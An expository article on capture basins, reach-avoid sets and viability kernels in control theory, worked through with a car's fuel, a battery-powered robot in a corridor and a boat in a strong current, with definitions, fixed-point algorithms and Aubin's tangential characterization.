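# Capture basins and reach-avoid sets: reaching a target while staying within limits

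## Definitions: states, limits, targets and the capture basin

In control theory, the capture basin of a target is the set of starting states from which a system, if steered well enough, can reach the target in finite time without breaking given limits on the way. Control engineers usually call it a reach-avoid set, since the system has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on one family of methods for computing such sets, lists aircraft landing, mid-air refuelling and route planning for large groups of vehicles among the applications.

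### A car, a tank and a petrol station

A car on a motorway is low on fuel, and there is a petrol station ahead. The *state* is everything about the system at one moment that matters for what it can do next. Here it consists of the distance d to the station in kilometres and the fuel q in the tank in litres. The driver chooses the speed, so speed is the *control*. It can take any value from 80 to 130 km/h, and the driver may not stop. The car burns 5 litres per 100 km at the lowest speed and 8 litres at the highest, with consumption rising in between. An *evolution* is the course of the state over time, from one starting state and under one choice of controls.

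The *constraint set* K contains the permitted states, here all those with fuel in the tank (q > 0). The *target* C is the part of K in which the car is at the station (d = 0 and q > 0), so reaching the station just as the tank empties does not count as success.

Suppose the car starts 40 km from the station. The trip takes 2 litres at 80 km/h and 3.2 litres at 130 km/h. With 4 litres on board, the car reaches the station at any permitted speed. With 3 litres, it arrives with a litre left at 80 km/h, but runs out of fuel after 37.5 km at 130 km/h. With 1.5 litres, it can travel at most 30 km, even at 80 km/h. The capture basin therefore contains the starts with 4 and 3 litres but not the one with 1.5. For a car that has not yet passed the station, the basin consists of all permitted states with q > 0.05d.

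Whether a state is in the capture basin does not depend on what the driver will actually do. A reckless driver with 3 litres starts in the basin but leaves it somewhere along the road.

### The definition and its quantifiers

In general, a control system follows an equation x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x(t) is the state at time t, u(t) is the control, taken from a permitted range, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. Write S(x₀) for the set of all evolutions that start at x₀ under some permitted choice of controls. The definition in Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, then comes to this:

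Capt(K, C) = { x₀ ∈ K : ∃ x(·) ∈ S(x₀), ∃ T ≥ 0, x(T) ∈ C and ∀ t ∈ [0, T], x(t) ∈ K }

In words, a starting state is in the capture basin if some choice of controls brings the state into the target at some finite time T and keeps it within the limits at every moment up to T.

A state belongs to the capture basin if at least one evolution starting from it succeeds, even if others fail. The arrival time T can be arbitrarily large but must be finite, so an evolution that approaches the target without ever reaching it does not qualify. T may also be zero, so the target is part of its own capture basin. An evolution that leaves K before reaching the target, even for an instant, does not qualify.

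The definition imposes no condition after arrival. A driver who reaches the station, doesn't refuel and runs out of fuel ten kilometres later has still met it. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) point this out for their own version in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, and they set aside a stricter problem in which the system must respect the limits until a fixed final time, even if it arrives earlier. The weaker requirement seems right for tasks that end once they succeed, but if a task includes staying somewhere, the target must be a place where the system can stay.

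If a starting state is outside Capt(K, C), every evolution from it either never reaches the target or leaves K first. No choice of controls can prevent this, so success from that state requires changing the target, the limits or the dynamics.

### When every evolution has to arrive

Replacing "some evolution" with "every evolution" in the definition gives what Aubin calls the *absorption basin*, Abs(K, C), the set of starting states from which all evolutions reach C in finite time and stay in K until then. In the motorway example, these are the states with q > 0.08d, from which the car arrives even at its least fuel-efficient speed. The absorption basin matters when nobody chooses the inputs or when someone chooses them badly.

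Many real systems have some inputs that an operator chooses and others, such as wind, that the operator can't control. Fisac and colleagues treat this as a game. An attacker tries to bring the system into the target while keeping it within the limits, and a defender tries to prevent this, possibly by pushing the system out of K. A start belongs to the capture basin of the game if the attacker can win whatever the defender does. If the defender sees the attacker's input at each instant and adapts to it, the capture basin is never larger than when the attacker has that advantage, and it may be smaller. Without a defender, the definition is the same as that of Capt(K, C) above, except that the game has a fixed final time.

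A *feedback rule* also removes the choice, by fixing the control as a function of the present state, for instance "always drive at 80". The system then has fixed dynamics. If exactly one evolution starts from each state, "some" and "every" mean the same thing, so the capture basin and the absorption basin coincide. The resulting set depends on the rule. "Always drive at 80" succeeds from every state in the original capture basin, while "always drive at 130" succeeds only from the original absorption basin.

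### Staying for ever, or until arrival

The *viability kernel* of K has no target. It contains the starts from which some choice of controls keeps the system within the limits for good. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write it with two quantifiers, where φ(t, x, u) is the state that the system reaches at time t from x under the control u:

Viab(K) = { x ∈ K : ∃ u, ∀ t ≥ 0, φ(t, x, u) ∈ K }

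On the motorway this set is empty, because the car burns fuel at every permitted speed and the example does not include refuelling. Here K is a *repeller*, meaning that every evolution leaves it in finite time, whatever the controls. K still contains a large capture basin, so a system that cannot stay within its limits forever may be able to finish a task before it leaves them.

If we change the example so that the driver can pull into a lay-by anywhere and switch off the engine, every state in K belongs to the viability kernel, including the car with 1.5 litres and 40 km to go. That car can keep fuel in its tank indefinitely, but it will never reach the petrol station. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives the same reason for adding a goal to a safety requirement, which is that a system guaranteed to stay safe may still achieve nothing.

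In general, neither the capture basin nor the viability kernel contains the other. However, *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) notes that if the system can stay in the target C forever once it is there, every starting state in the capture basin also belongs to the viability kernel. This is because the system can reach C within the limits and then remain there.

A further set combines both kinds of success. The *viability kernel with target*, Viab(K, C), contains the starts from which some evolution stays in K for ever or stays in K until it reaches C. Aubin credits the concept to the mathematician Marc Quincampoix. It satisfies a simple identity:

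Viab(K, C) = Viab(K) ∪ Capt(K, C)

To see why, take a start in Viab(K, C) and an evolution from it that meets the combined condition. If the evolution stays in K forever, the start belongs to Viab(K). If it reaches C within the limits, the start belongs to Capt(K, C). Conversely, a start in either set has an evolution that meets the combined condition.

Aubin proves a sharper form that replaces Viab(K) with Viab(K \ C), where K \ C is K with the target removed. This holds because an evolution that stays in K forever either enters C at some time, so its start is in the capture basin, or never enters C, so it stays in K \ C. If K \ C is a repeller, meaning the system cannot stay within the limits forever without reaching the target, then Viab(K \ C) is empty and the kernel with target equals the capture basin. In that case, a method that computes kernels with targets also computes capture basins.

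The two versions of the car show how much the sets can change when only the controls differ. The conditions on q and d apply to a car that has not yet passed the station.

| Set | Starts it contains | Driver may not stop | Driver may park anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capt(K, C) | some evolution reaches C within K | q > 0.05d | q > 0.05d |
| Abs(K, C) | every evolution reaches C within K | q > 0.08d | only C itself |
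| Viab(K) | some evolution stays in K for ever | none | all of K |
| Viab(K, C) | some evolution stays in K for ever or until it reaches C | q > 0.05d | all of K |

The identity depends on the word "some". With "every" in its place, the combined set can be larger than the union of its two parts. Suppose the driver may park, and starts with 4 litres at 40 km. Every evolution meets the combined condition, because it either reaches the station with fuel left or stops for good on the way with fuel left. But not every evolution reaches the station, since the driver may park, and not every evolution keeps fuel in the tank for ever, since the driver may drive past the station until the tank is empty. This starting state is therefore in the combined set but in neither of its parts.

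### Attractors and their basins

An *attractor* is a set of states that a system with fixed dynamics tends towards as time goes to infinity, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which this happens. A cup of coffee left on a table has room temperature as its attractor, whatever temperature it starts at. In the usual model of cooling, coffee starting at any other temperature keeps getting closer to room temperature but never reaches it, so the capture basin of *exactly* room temperature contains only that temperature.

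Aubin remarks that the physical sciences have favoured long-run behaviour around attractors and neglected how systems behave before reaching them, although economic, social and biological systems spend much of their time in that transient phase.

### Where the names come from

"Capture basin" is a term from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems can keep within limits. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) write in *Viability Theory* that the theory began in 1976 as a mathematical translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. They represent chance by a differential inclusion, a law of motion that allows several velocities at each state, and necessity by the requirement that the state be in K at every instant. They call their method inverse because they fix a property in advance and look for the starting states from which some evolution,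 or every evolution, has it, rather than following evolutions from each start and recording what happens. The central objects of the theory are therefore sets of starting states.

In the lecture notes *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (1999) uses "capture basin" only for the starting states from which the system reaches C at all, and "viable-capture basin" for those from which it reaches C before leaving K. By 2011, "capture basin" covers both, and the notation includes K. The 2011 book also calls K the "environment", which can mislead readers who expect the word to mean the system's surroundings.

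The term "reach-avoid" comes from control engineering, particularly work on hybrid systems. These systems combine continuous motion with jumps between modes, as when an autopilot switches from cruise to descent. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, connect the two traditions by taking "capture basin" from viability theory and "reach-avoid" from earlier work on air traffic. In their example, two aircraft must each pass through a window in space and time while keeping clear of each other in uncertain wind. Fisac and colleagues treat "capture basin" and "reach-avoid set" as names for the same thing.

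One important difference is that engineers normally compute with a time horizon, and they distinguish between reaching the target exactly at the end of it and reaching the target at any time within it. Bansal and colleagues use "set" for the first case and "tube" for the second. Under that convention, the closest concept to the capture basin is the *backward reach-avoid tube*, a term now common in the field, although many authors also call it a "reach-avoid set". Unlike the capture basin, the tube has a deadline. If the deadline is 15 minutes, a car 40 km from the station is outside the tube even with a full tank, because it would have to average 160 km/h. The capture basin is the union of the tubes for all finite deadlines. Notation also varies between papers. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) uses L for the target and G for the unsafe states, while *Neural Backward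 Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) does the reverse.

### Two questions for the cases

Capture basins and basins of attraction are both sets of starting states, grouped by where the system can end up. Unlike a basin of attraction, a capture basin is defined with a choice of controls, limits the system must stay within, and a target it must reach in finite time. These differences can shrink in practice. A feedback rule fixes the dynamics, and if the target is large enough, a trajectory that only tends towards an attractor may reach the target in finite time. How much difference remains depends on the system.

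A purpose such as "get to the petrol station before the tank is empty" has a target, a limit and a point at which the job is over. A basin of attraction describes only a tendency towards some set of states, and a viability kernel only the ability to respect the limit. Capt(K, C) accounts for all three, but it describes what a system *could* do from a given start, and it is not obvious that this is enough to describe what the system is for.

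## A battery-powered robot: computing a capture basin step by step

If a system has a finite number of states and moves in steps, a short procedure finds its capture basin exactly. A robot in a corridor of five cells is an example small enough to check by hand. The cells are numbered 0 to 4, and cell 0 has a charger. The robot must visit cell 4 without letting its battery run flat.

At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Each step uses one unit of charge, except that staying in cell 0 fills the battery to its capacity B. The state is a pair (p, b), where p is the cell and b is the charge, and the control is the choice of move. The charge must stay at 1 or more, so K contains the pairs with b between 1 and B. The target C contains the states of K with p = 4. With B = 5, K has 25 states and C has five of them.

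A *successor* of a state is any state the robot can reach from it in one step. The successors of (2, 3) are (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2). The successors of (2, 1) all have an empty battery, so they lie outside K. The definitions of the capture basin and the viability kernel stay the same, except that time is counted in steps.

### Growing a set from the target

The capture algorithm starts with C and adds every state of K that has a successor already in the set. It repeats this until a round adds nothing new.

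With B = 5, round 1 adds the states (3, 2) to (3, 5), from which the robot can reach cell 4 in one step with some charge left. It leaves out (3, 1), because the robot would arrive with an empty battery. Round 2 adds (2, 3), (2, 4) and (2, 5), and round 3 adds (1, 4) and (1, 5). Round 4 reaches the charger in cell 0 but adds only (0, 5), where the battery is full. Round 5 adds the other four states in cell 0, since charging takes the robot from each of them to (0, 5). Round 6 adds (1, 2) and (1, 3), where the robot has too little charge to go straight to cell 4 but enough to get back to the charger. Round 7 adds nothing, so the capture basin has 21 of the 25 permitted states.

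The table gives the round in which each state enters the set, with 0 for the target and a dash for the four states that never enter.

| Charge | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | – | – | – | 0 |

Each number is also the smallest number of steps in which the robot can reach cell 4 within the limits. From (1, 2) it needs six steps: one back to cell 0, one to charge and four to cell 4. *Inner and Outer Capture Basin Approximation with Support Vector Machines* (Chapel and Deffuant, 2011) defines the capture basin as the set of states where this minimal time is finite. The time is set to infinity where no permitted route exists.

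### Shrinking a set from the limits

The kernel algorithm instead starts with all of K. In each round, it deletes every state that has no successor left in the set, and it stops when a round deletes nothing.

With B = 5, round 1 deletes the four states with one unit of charge outside cell 0. Round 2 deletes (2, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 2) because all their successors have been deleted, but keeps (1, 2), from which the robot can reach the charger. Round 3 deletes (3, 3) and (4, 3), and round 4 deletes (4, 4). The remaining 15 states are those from which the robot can get back to cell 0 with at least one unit left, and they form the viability kernel.

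All 15 also belong to the capture basin, because a robot that can reach the charger can fill up and go to cell 4. The basin has six more states: (3, 2), (3, 3) and the four states in cell 4 with less than a full battery. In these states the robot is at the target or can reach it, but it then runs out of charge whatever it does.

More charge never hurts this robot, so a single number per cell describes each set. For cells 0 to 4 in order, the smallest sufficient charges are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 for the capture basin and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the viability kernel. Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, use this property in a model of vehicles with a limited battery and designated reload points, whose actions may also have random outcomes. They leave the charge out of the state and compute the minimum charge needed at each location.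 A robot with a capacity of 1,000 would have 5,000 permitted states, but five numbers would still describe each set.

### Choosing the moves

The robot stays within its limits forever if each move it makes leads to another state in the viability kernel. Aubin calls the collection of such moves the *regulation map* and proves that, for systems that move in steps, any rule that picks its moves from this map keeps the system in the kernel.

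The corresponding rule for the capture basin, to stay inside it, does not guarantee that the robot reaches the target. With B = 5, a robot that stays on the charger never leaves the basin and could reach cell 4 from there at any time, but it never goes. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that picks the next state freely. The task is to reach state 1 eventually. Since state 1 is always one step away, picking 0 now does not reduce the best result still achievable. A rule that picks the action with the best achievable result may therefore pick 0 every time and never reach state 1.

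They avoid this by choosing the shortest deadline that still allows the best result and counting down from it. The numbers in the table give the robot a similar countdown. If it always moves to a state whose number is one lower, it must arrive, because a positive whole number that drops by one at each step eventually reaches zero.

### Least and greatest fixed points

The two algorithms are closely related. For any set S of states in K, let

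F(S) = C ∪ { x ∈ K : some successor of x is in S }

The capture algorithm applies F repeatedly, starting from C, until it reaches a *fixed point* of F, a set S with F(S) = S. The capture basin is the *least* fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point contains it. This is because any fixed point must contain C, and therefore every state of K with a successor in C, and so on through all the rounds.

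If we apply F repeatedly to K instead, the sets shrink to the *greatest* fixed point, which contains every other fixed point and is called the viability kernel with target, Viab(K, C). The kernel algorithm above does the same without the target in the formula, so it gives the plain kernel Viab(K). Both procedures work because F is *monotone*, meaning that adding states to S never removes states from F(S). They finish because K is finite, so states can be added or removed only finitely many times.

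With B = 5, the least and greatest fixed points of F are the same 21 states, but with B = 4 they differ. A robot that leaves the charger with a full battery then reaches cell 4 with no charge left, so the capture algorithm stops at (1, 4), one cell short of the charger, having found 10 of the 20 permitted states. The viability kernel also has 10 states, but the two sets share only four: (1, 4), (2, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4). From these, the robot can either go to cell 4 or return to the charger and stay there, but not both.

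The greatest fixed point of F therefore has 16 states. Six of them are in the kernel but not in the capture basin. In (0, 4), for example, the robot is fully charged and on the charger, and it can stay there, so (0, 4) is its own successor. Applying F to a set that contains (0, 4) therefore keeps it, although no permitted route leads from it to cell 4. The capture algorithm never adds (0, 4), because it adds only states with a chain of successors that ends in C.

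### After the robot arrives

A robot that starts at (0, 5) with B = 5 reaches cell 4 with one unit of charge, and one step later its battery is empty. It has still completed the task, like the driver who runs out of fuel after reaching the petrol station.

If the robot must also survive the visit, the remedy is to shrink the target. Instead of all of C, the robot should aim for the part of C from which it can stay within the limits for ever, and the starting states that can do this form the set

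Capt(K, C ∩ Viab(K))

This set contains exactly the starting states from which some evolution visits C and never leaves K. If the robot reaches the smaller target, it can continue along an evolution that stays in K. Conversely, if an evolution visits C and never leaves K, its state when it visits C must belong to Viab(K).

For this robot, the smaller target contains the states in cell 4 with at least five units of charge, enough to get back to the charger with one left. A round trip from the charger therefore needs B = 9, because the robot uses four units each way and must have one left at the end.

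| Capacity B | Permitted states | Capt(K, C) | Viab(K) | Capt(K, C ∩ Viab(K)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 15 | 1 |
| 8 | 40 | 36 | 30 | 10 |
| 9 | 45 | 41 | 35 | 35 |

With B = 5, the robot can both visit cell 4 and survive only if it starts at (4, 5), already in cell 4 and fully charged. From each of the other 14 viable states, it can visit cell 4 or survive, but not both. The number of starts that allow both rises slowly up to B = 8, then jumps from 10 to 35 at B = 9 because the robot can now do both starting from the charger. The ordinary capture basin is already large at B = 5 and does not show this threshold.

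Blahoudek and colleagues count a run as successful only if it reaches the target and never exhausts the battery, before or after getting there. Cubuktepe, Blahoudek and Topcu (2021), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning*, look for the smallest capacity that allows such a run, since batteries can make up half the weight of a small drone. They find it by binary search, trying a smaller or larger capacity after each test. Their model allows the charge to fall to zero, so for this robot the smallest capacity would be 8 instead of 9.

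The remedy also works when an opponent interferes and the task has a deadline, as Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) prove in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. They extend it to tasks with several targets in a fixed order by shrinking each target to the part from which the system can still complete the rest of the task. This extension can fail if there is an opponent and the limits become stricter after the first target.

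In the counterexample, only the opponent moves the system, which is a point on a line. The point must visit a first goal and then a second, and must avoid an obstacle between the two visits. The first goal is open twice, once before the obstacle appears and once after it has gone. The early visit counts if the opponent steers the point clear of the obstacle, and the late visit counts if the opponent steers the point into it, because the point has to avoid the obstacle only after the visit that counts. The point therefore succeeds whatever the opponent does, but the method wrongly classes the starting position as a failure. The shrunken target leaves out the early visit because the opponent can still push the point into the obstacle afterward, and the opponent can make the point miss the late visit by moving it at full speed.

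### The task as an "until"

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing how things change over time. The robot's task can be written in it as "K until C", meaning that the charge stays at 1 or more until the robot is in cell 4. So and colleagues treat reach-avoid problems and "until" as equivalent, which lets them use methods from program verification.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses "until" as an example of a requirement with two parts. It models a program run as an infinite sequence of states and a *property* as a set of such sequences. A *safety* property rules out some bad event. If a run violates it, the violation happens at a definite point, and no continuation from there can satisfy the property. A *liveness* property requires some good event, and every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

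The safety part of the robot's task is that the battery never runs flat before the robot reaches cell 4. The liveness part is that the robot eventually reaches cell 4 with charge left. A robot with an empty battery in cell 2 has permanently violated the safety part. A robot that charges forever violates the liveness part, but we can't say at any step that it has failed, because it might still set off at the next one.

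Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof begins with the smallest safety property that contains the given one. For "K until C", this is the set of runs that stay in K forever or until they reach C. The same condition defines the viability kernel with target. With B = 4, the robot can meet the safety part from 16 starts but the whole task from only 10.

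The existence of such a split is not very informative in itself, since they also prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties if there are at least two states. The split is useful because safety and liveness need different kinds of proof. We prove a safety property by showing that something remains true at every step, as membership of the viability kernel does under the regulation map. We prove a liveness property by finding a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever, such as the robot's number of remaining steps.

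Their definition of liveness does not depend on how the system moves, because the continuation may be any sequence of states, including one that no robot could follow. A robot at (2, 2) has not yet violated the safety part, and the definition allows its next state to be cell 4 with a full battery. But the robot cannot reach the charger or cell 4 before its charge runs out. The capture basin excludes (2, 2) because it is defined using only moves that the robot can make.

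### What game theorists call an attractor

Computer scientists use the capture algorithm to solve games on graphs, but they call its result an *attractor*. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which two players, Eve and Adam, move a token along the edges of a graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses where the token goes next. Eve wants the token to reach a target set, and Adam wants to prevent it.

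The attractor of the target is the set of vertices from which Eve can force a visit to the target. The computation starts with the target and repeatedly adds Eve's vertices that have at least one successor in the set and Adam's vertices whose successors are all in it. If every vertex belongs to Eve and the graph contains only the states of K and the moves between them, this is the capture algorithm. If every vertex belongs to Adam instead, it gives the absorption basin, which for the robot is just cell 4, because Adam could keep a robot that starts elsewhere from reaching it.

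In graph games, an "attractor" is a set of starting points, so it is closer to a basin of attraction than to an attractor in dynamical systems. Unlike a basin of attraction, it requires reaching the target in finitely many steps.

The game version also shows how reaching and staying are related. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states the general rule that outside a player's attractor, that player has no move into it and the opponent always has a move that stays out. The kernel algorithm is an instance of this rule. The 10 states it deletes when B = 5 are those from which every sequence of moves ends with a flat battery. They form the attractor of an opponent who wants the battery to run flat, even if that opponent never moves.

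Computing the attractor takes time proportional to the number of edges, as Bose and colleagues note. The problem can be much harder with several target sets. If Eve must visit at least one vertex from each set, in any order, deciding whether she can win is PSPACE-complete, even if each set has at most three vertices. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input.

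### From cells to grids

Most physical systems move continuously, so there is no finite list of states to work through. The mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre adapted the kernel and capture algorithms to a grid of points covering K, with time divided into short steps. Under suitable conditions, the computed sets approach the true ones as the grid becomes finer and the steps shorter.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 points along each axis, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points, one with four needs 100 million and one with six needs a trillion. Aubin puts the practical limit at about four or five dimensions. Simulating one evolution at a time needs far less memory but takes much longer, and a simulation that stops after a finite time can't in general show that a system will stay within its limits for ever.

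Chapel and Deffuant replace part of the stored table with a boundary learned from labelled grid points, and *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* uses a neural network for spacecraft docking. If an approximation lies entirely inside the true basin, Chapel and Deffuant's controller is certain to reach the target from any state in it. An approximation that extends beyond the true basin may include states with no permitted route to the target.

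## A boat in a strong current: reaching a place where it cannot stay

Some continuous systems are simple enough that we can find their capture basins with geometry instead of a grid. One is a boat in a current that runs faster than the boat can travel. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo posed the problem for airships in 1929 and published it in 1931, asking how to steer through a known wind to reach a goal in the shortest time. To find the capture basin, we only need to ask where the craft can start and still reach the goal at all.

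Suppose a river flows at 2 m/s in the same direction everywhere, and a boat can move through the water at up to 1 m/s in any direction. The state is the boat's position (x, y) in metres, with x measured downstream and y across the river. The control is the boat's velocity relative to the water, (u₁, u₂). The target C is a dock at the point (0, 0). A weir crosses the river 100 m downstream of the dock, and K is the water down to the edge of the weir. The river is so wide that its banks do not matter.

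### Thirty degrees either side of the current

Over the ground, the boat's velocity is (2 + u₁, u₂), with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1. If we draw these velocities as arrows from one point, their tips fill a disc of radius 1 centred 2 units downstream. The two arrows at the widest angle to the current are tangent to the disc. Each forms a right-angled triangle with the line to the disc's centre, which is the hypotenuse and has length 2, and a radius of length 1, which is opposite the arrow's angle to the current. The sine of that angle is 1/2, so the boat can travel only within 30° of the current. Bonnard, Cots and colleagues (2022), in *Abnormal Geodesics in 2D-Zermelo Navigation Problems in the Case of Revolution*, use the same two tangents to find the limiting directions in any current faster than the boat.

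To travel at the full 30°, the boat must point partly upstream, 120° away from the direction of the current. Pointing straight across the river gives an angle of only about 27°, because the boat then drifts downstream faster.

Changing course on the way does not widen the range. Any trip is a sum of many short moves, each within 30° of the current, and a sum of such moves is also within 30° of the current. The boat can therefore reach the dock only if the dock lies within 30° of straight downstream, and in that case a straight course will do. The capture basin is a wedge that opens upstream:

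Capt(K, C) = { (x, y) : x ≤ 0 and |y| ≤ |x|/√3 }

At 100 m upstream, the wedge extends 57.7 m to either side of the centre line. From the middle, the trip can take anything from 33 seconds, with the boat heading downstream at full speed, to 100 seconds, with the boat pointing upstream all the way. From the edge, the only possible course takes 67 seconds. Bonnard and colleagues prove more generally that, for short trips in a strong current, the paths in the limiting directions are both the fastest and the slowest to the places they reach.

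### Capture without an attractor

Whatever the driver does, the boat moves downstream at 1 m/s or more, so it cannot hold still anywhere. It cannot settle at the dock or keep coming back to it, so no feedback rule makes the dock an attractor.

The dock nevertheless has a large capture basin, which covers almost 5,800 m² in the first 100 m upstream alone. A single feedback rule, steering so that the boat moves straight towards the dock, works from every point in the basin. After reaching the dock, the boat passes it and goes over the weir at most 100 seconds later.

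In practice, a boatman would tie the boat to a post. The rope changes the dynamics at the dock so that the boat can stay there. It does not change the capture basin, because it can only be used once the boat has arrived.

### An island upstream of the dock

We now add an island of radius 10 m to the river, with its centre 50 m upstream of the dock. The boat may touch the shore but not go aground, so we remove the island's interior from K.

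A boat that approaches the island head-on can move away from the centre line at an angle of at most 30°. Two lines at this angle just touch the island, one on each side, and meet on the centre line upstream, at a distance d from the island's centre. The radius to a point of contact is perpendicular to the line there, so sin 30° = 10/d and d = 20 m. The lines and the shore enclose a triangle with a curved base. Its tip is at (−70, 0), and its sides touch the island at (−55, 8.7) and (−55, −8.7).

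From any point inside this triangle, every course ends on the island. A boat at (−69, 0), for example, is in open water 9 m from the shore. If it points straight upstream, it drifts downstream at 1 m/s and hits the island after 9 seconds, and no other course delays the collision longer. The boat stays within every limit during those 9 seconds, even though it can no longer avoid the collision.

The triangle covers only about 68 m². Elsewhere in the wedge, the boat can pass the island on at least one side and still reach the dock, and from the water just behind the island it can go straight to the dock. The new capture basin is therefore the old wedge minus the island and the triangle.

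### A line that the boat can cross only one way

The current has a component of 2 × sin 30° = 1 m/s perpendicular to each side of the triangle, pointing inward. The boat's own speed is at most 1 m/s, so it can cancel this component but not overcome it. If the boat crosses into the triangle, it cannot get out again except by hitting the island. Likewise, at the outer edges of the wedge, the current pushes the boat out of the basin at 1 m/s, and a boat that has crossed an edge cannot return.

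De Doná and Lévine (2013), in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call such a boundary *semipermeable*, a notion they take from Rufus Isaacs's work on differential games. They study the viability kernel, which involves no target, and call it the admissible set. Without the weir, this set would be all the water outside the island and the triangle. They prove that, wherever the set's boundary lies strictly inside the limits, no evolution can cross it from outside to inside without first breaking a limit.

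A boat outside the set cannot get into it while keeping within the limits. If it could, it could then continue along a path that keeps within the limits for ever. The two paths together would keep within the limits, so the boat would have been in the set from the start, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to a capture basin if the second path leads to the target.

De Doná and Lévine also show that a path along such a boundary must meet the limit at a tangent, as the sides of the triangle do at the shore. Their introductory example is a particle that moves towards a wall and can use only a limited force to turn. It has to start turning some way before the wall, and if it only just avoids a collision, it grazes the wall.

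### Testing a set by its edge

We found the boat's capture basin by working out every possible path. Aubin's tangential characterization lets us check a proposed basin without following any path. This test needs a definition of "tangent" that also works at corners, because even this simple basin has several corners.

Let D be a set and x a point in it. A direction v belongs to the *contingent cone* T_D(x), also called the tangent cone, if there are positive numbers hₙ that shrink to 0 and directions vₙ that approach v such that x + hₙvₙ is in D for every n. This means that ever smaller steps from x, in directions that approach v, end in D.

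At an interior point of D, the contingent cone contains every direction. On a straight edge, it contains the directions along the edge and those into the set. At the tip of the doomed triangle, the basin surrounds a wedge that opens downstream, so its contingent cone consists of all directions at least 30° from the current. The boat can travel only in directions at most 30° from the current, so the only directions it can take within the cone are the two at exactly 30°. These correspond to the last two courses that clear the island.

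*Nagumo's theorem*, from 1942, connects these cones with motion. For a system without controls, x′ = f(x) with f continuous, and a closed set D, it states that the following are equivalent:

- from every point of D, some evolution stays in D for at least a short time;
- f(x) belongs to T_D(x) at every point x of D.

The second statement follows from the first because a path that stays in D has a velocity tangent to D. For the converse, Aubin builds a path from many short steps, each of which follows f briefly, then moves to the nearest point of D. Because f is tangent to D, these corrections become negligible compared with the steps as the steps get shorter, and the broken paths have a limit that obeys x′ = f(x) and stays in D. He remarks that mathematicians seem to have forgotten the theorem and then rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

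In a system with controls, write F(x) for the set of velocities available at x. For the boat, this is the same disc at every point. It is enough if one of these velocities is tangent. Aubin's characterization then says that, if K and C are closed and K is a repeller, Capt(K, C) is the largest closed set D between C and K such that

F(x) ∩ T_D(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in D \ C

Aubin's lecture notes prove this for systems without controls. His paper *Viability Kernels and Capture Basins of Sets Under Differential Inclusions* (2001) treats systems with several possible velocities at each state. In *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, Aubin and Lesne state the version above and apply it to the physics problem of finding the states in a valley of an energy landscape from which a system with limited speed can climb to the rim in a given time. They show that it is enough for K \ C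 to be a repeller.

The theorem also requires that the graph of F be closed, that its speeds grow at most linearly with the distance from the origin, and that each set F(x) be convex, meaning that it contains every velocity on the straight line between any two of its members. The disc meets all three requirements. The set of a sailboat's velocities is not convex, because the boat cannot sail straight into the wind. But by making its tacks short enough, it can follow a path as close as we like to a straight line upwind. *On Zermelo's planar navigation problem for convex bodies* (2025) includes an example whose control set can be read as a sailboat's velocities with the gaps filled in.

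For the boat, the test shows why the basin must leave out the whole triangle. If we kept the triangle, the test would fail at the island's upstream point, (−60, 0), because the tangent directions there run along the shore or away from the island, while every velocity of the boat has a component of at least 1 m/s towards it. Cutting away a thin strip of water along the shore just moves the failure to the edge of the strip. The failure disappears only once that edge makes an angle of 30° with the current.

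No such condition applies on C itself. None could hold there, because the basin's tangent directions at the dock all point upstream and the boat cannot travel upstream.

### The proof, by hitting and exit times

An evolution's *hitting time* ω_C is the first moment it is in C, and its *exit time* τ_K is the moment it leaves K. Either time is infinite if the event never happens. A boat that starts between the dock and the island, 30 m upstream of the dock, and runs downstream at full speed has a hitting time of 10 seconds and an exit time of 43 seconds. The doomed boat at (−69, 0) has an infinite hitting time and an exit time of at most 9 seconds on every course.

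An evolution reaches the target within the limits if its hitting time ω_C is finite and no greater than its exit time τ_K. When K is a repeller, every exit time is finite, so a starting point belongs to the capture basin exactly when ω_C − τ_K ≤ 0 for some evolution from it.

The capture basin itself passes the test. A successful evolution stays inside the basin until it reaches the target, because the remainder of the evolution from each state is also successful. The evolution's velocity is therefore tangent to the basin. The basin is also closed. Near any given point, the exit times have a common upper bound, which also bounds the hitting times, so a sequence of successful evolutions has a limit that also reaches the target in finite time.

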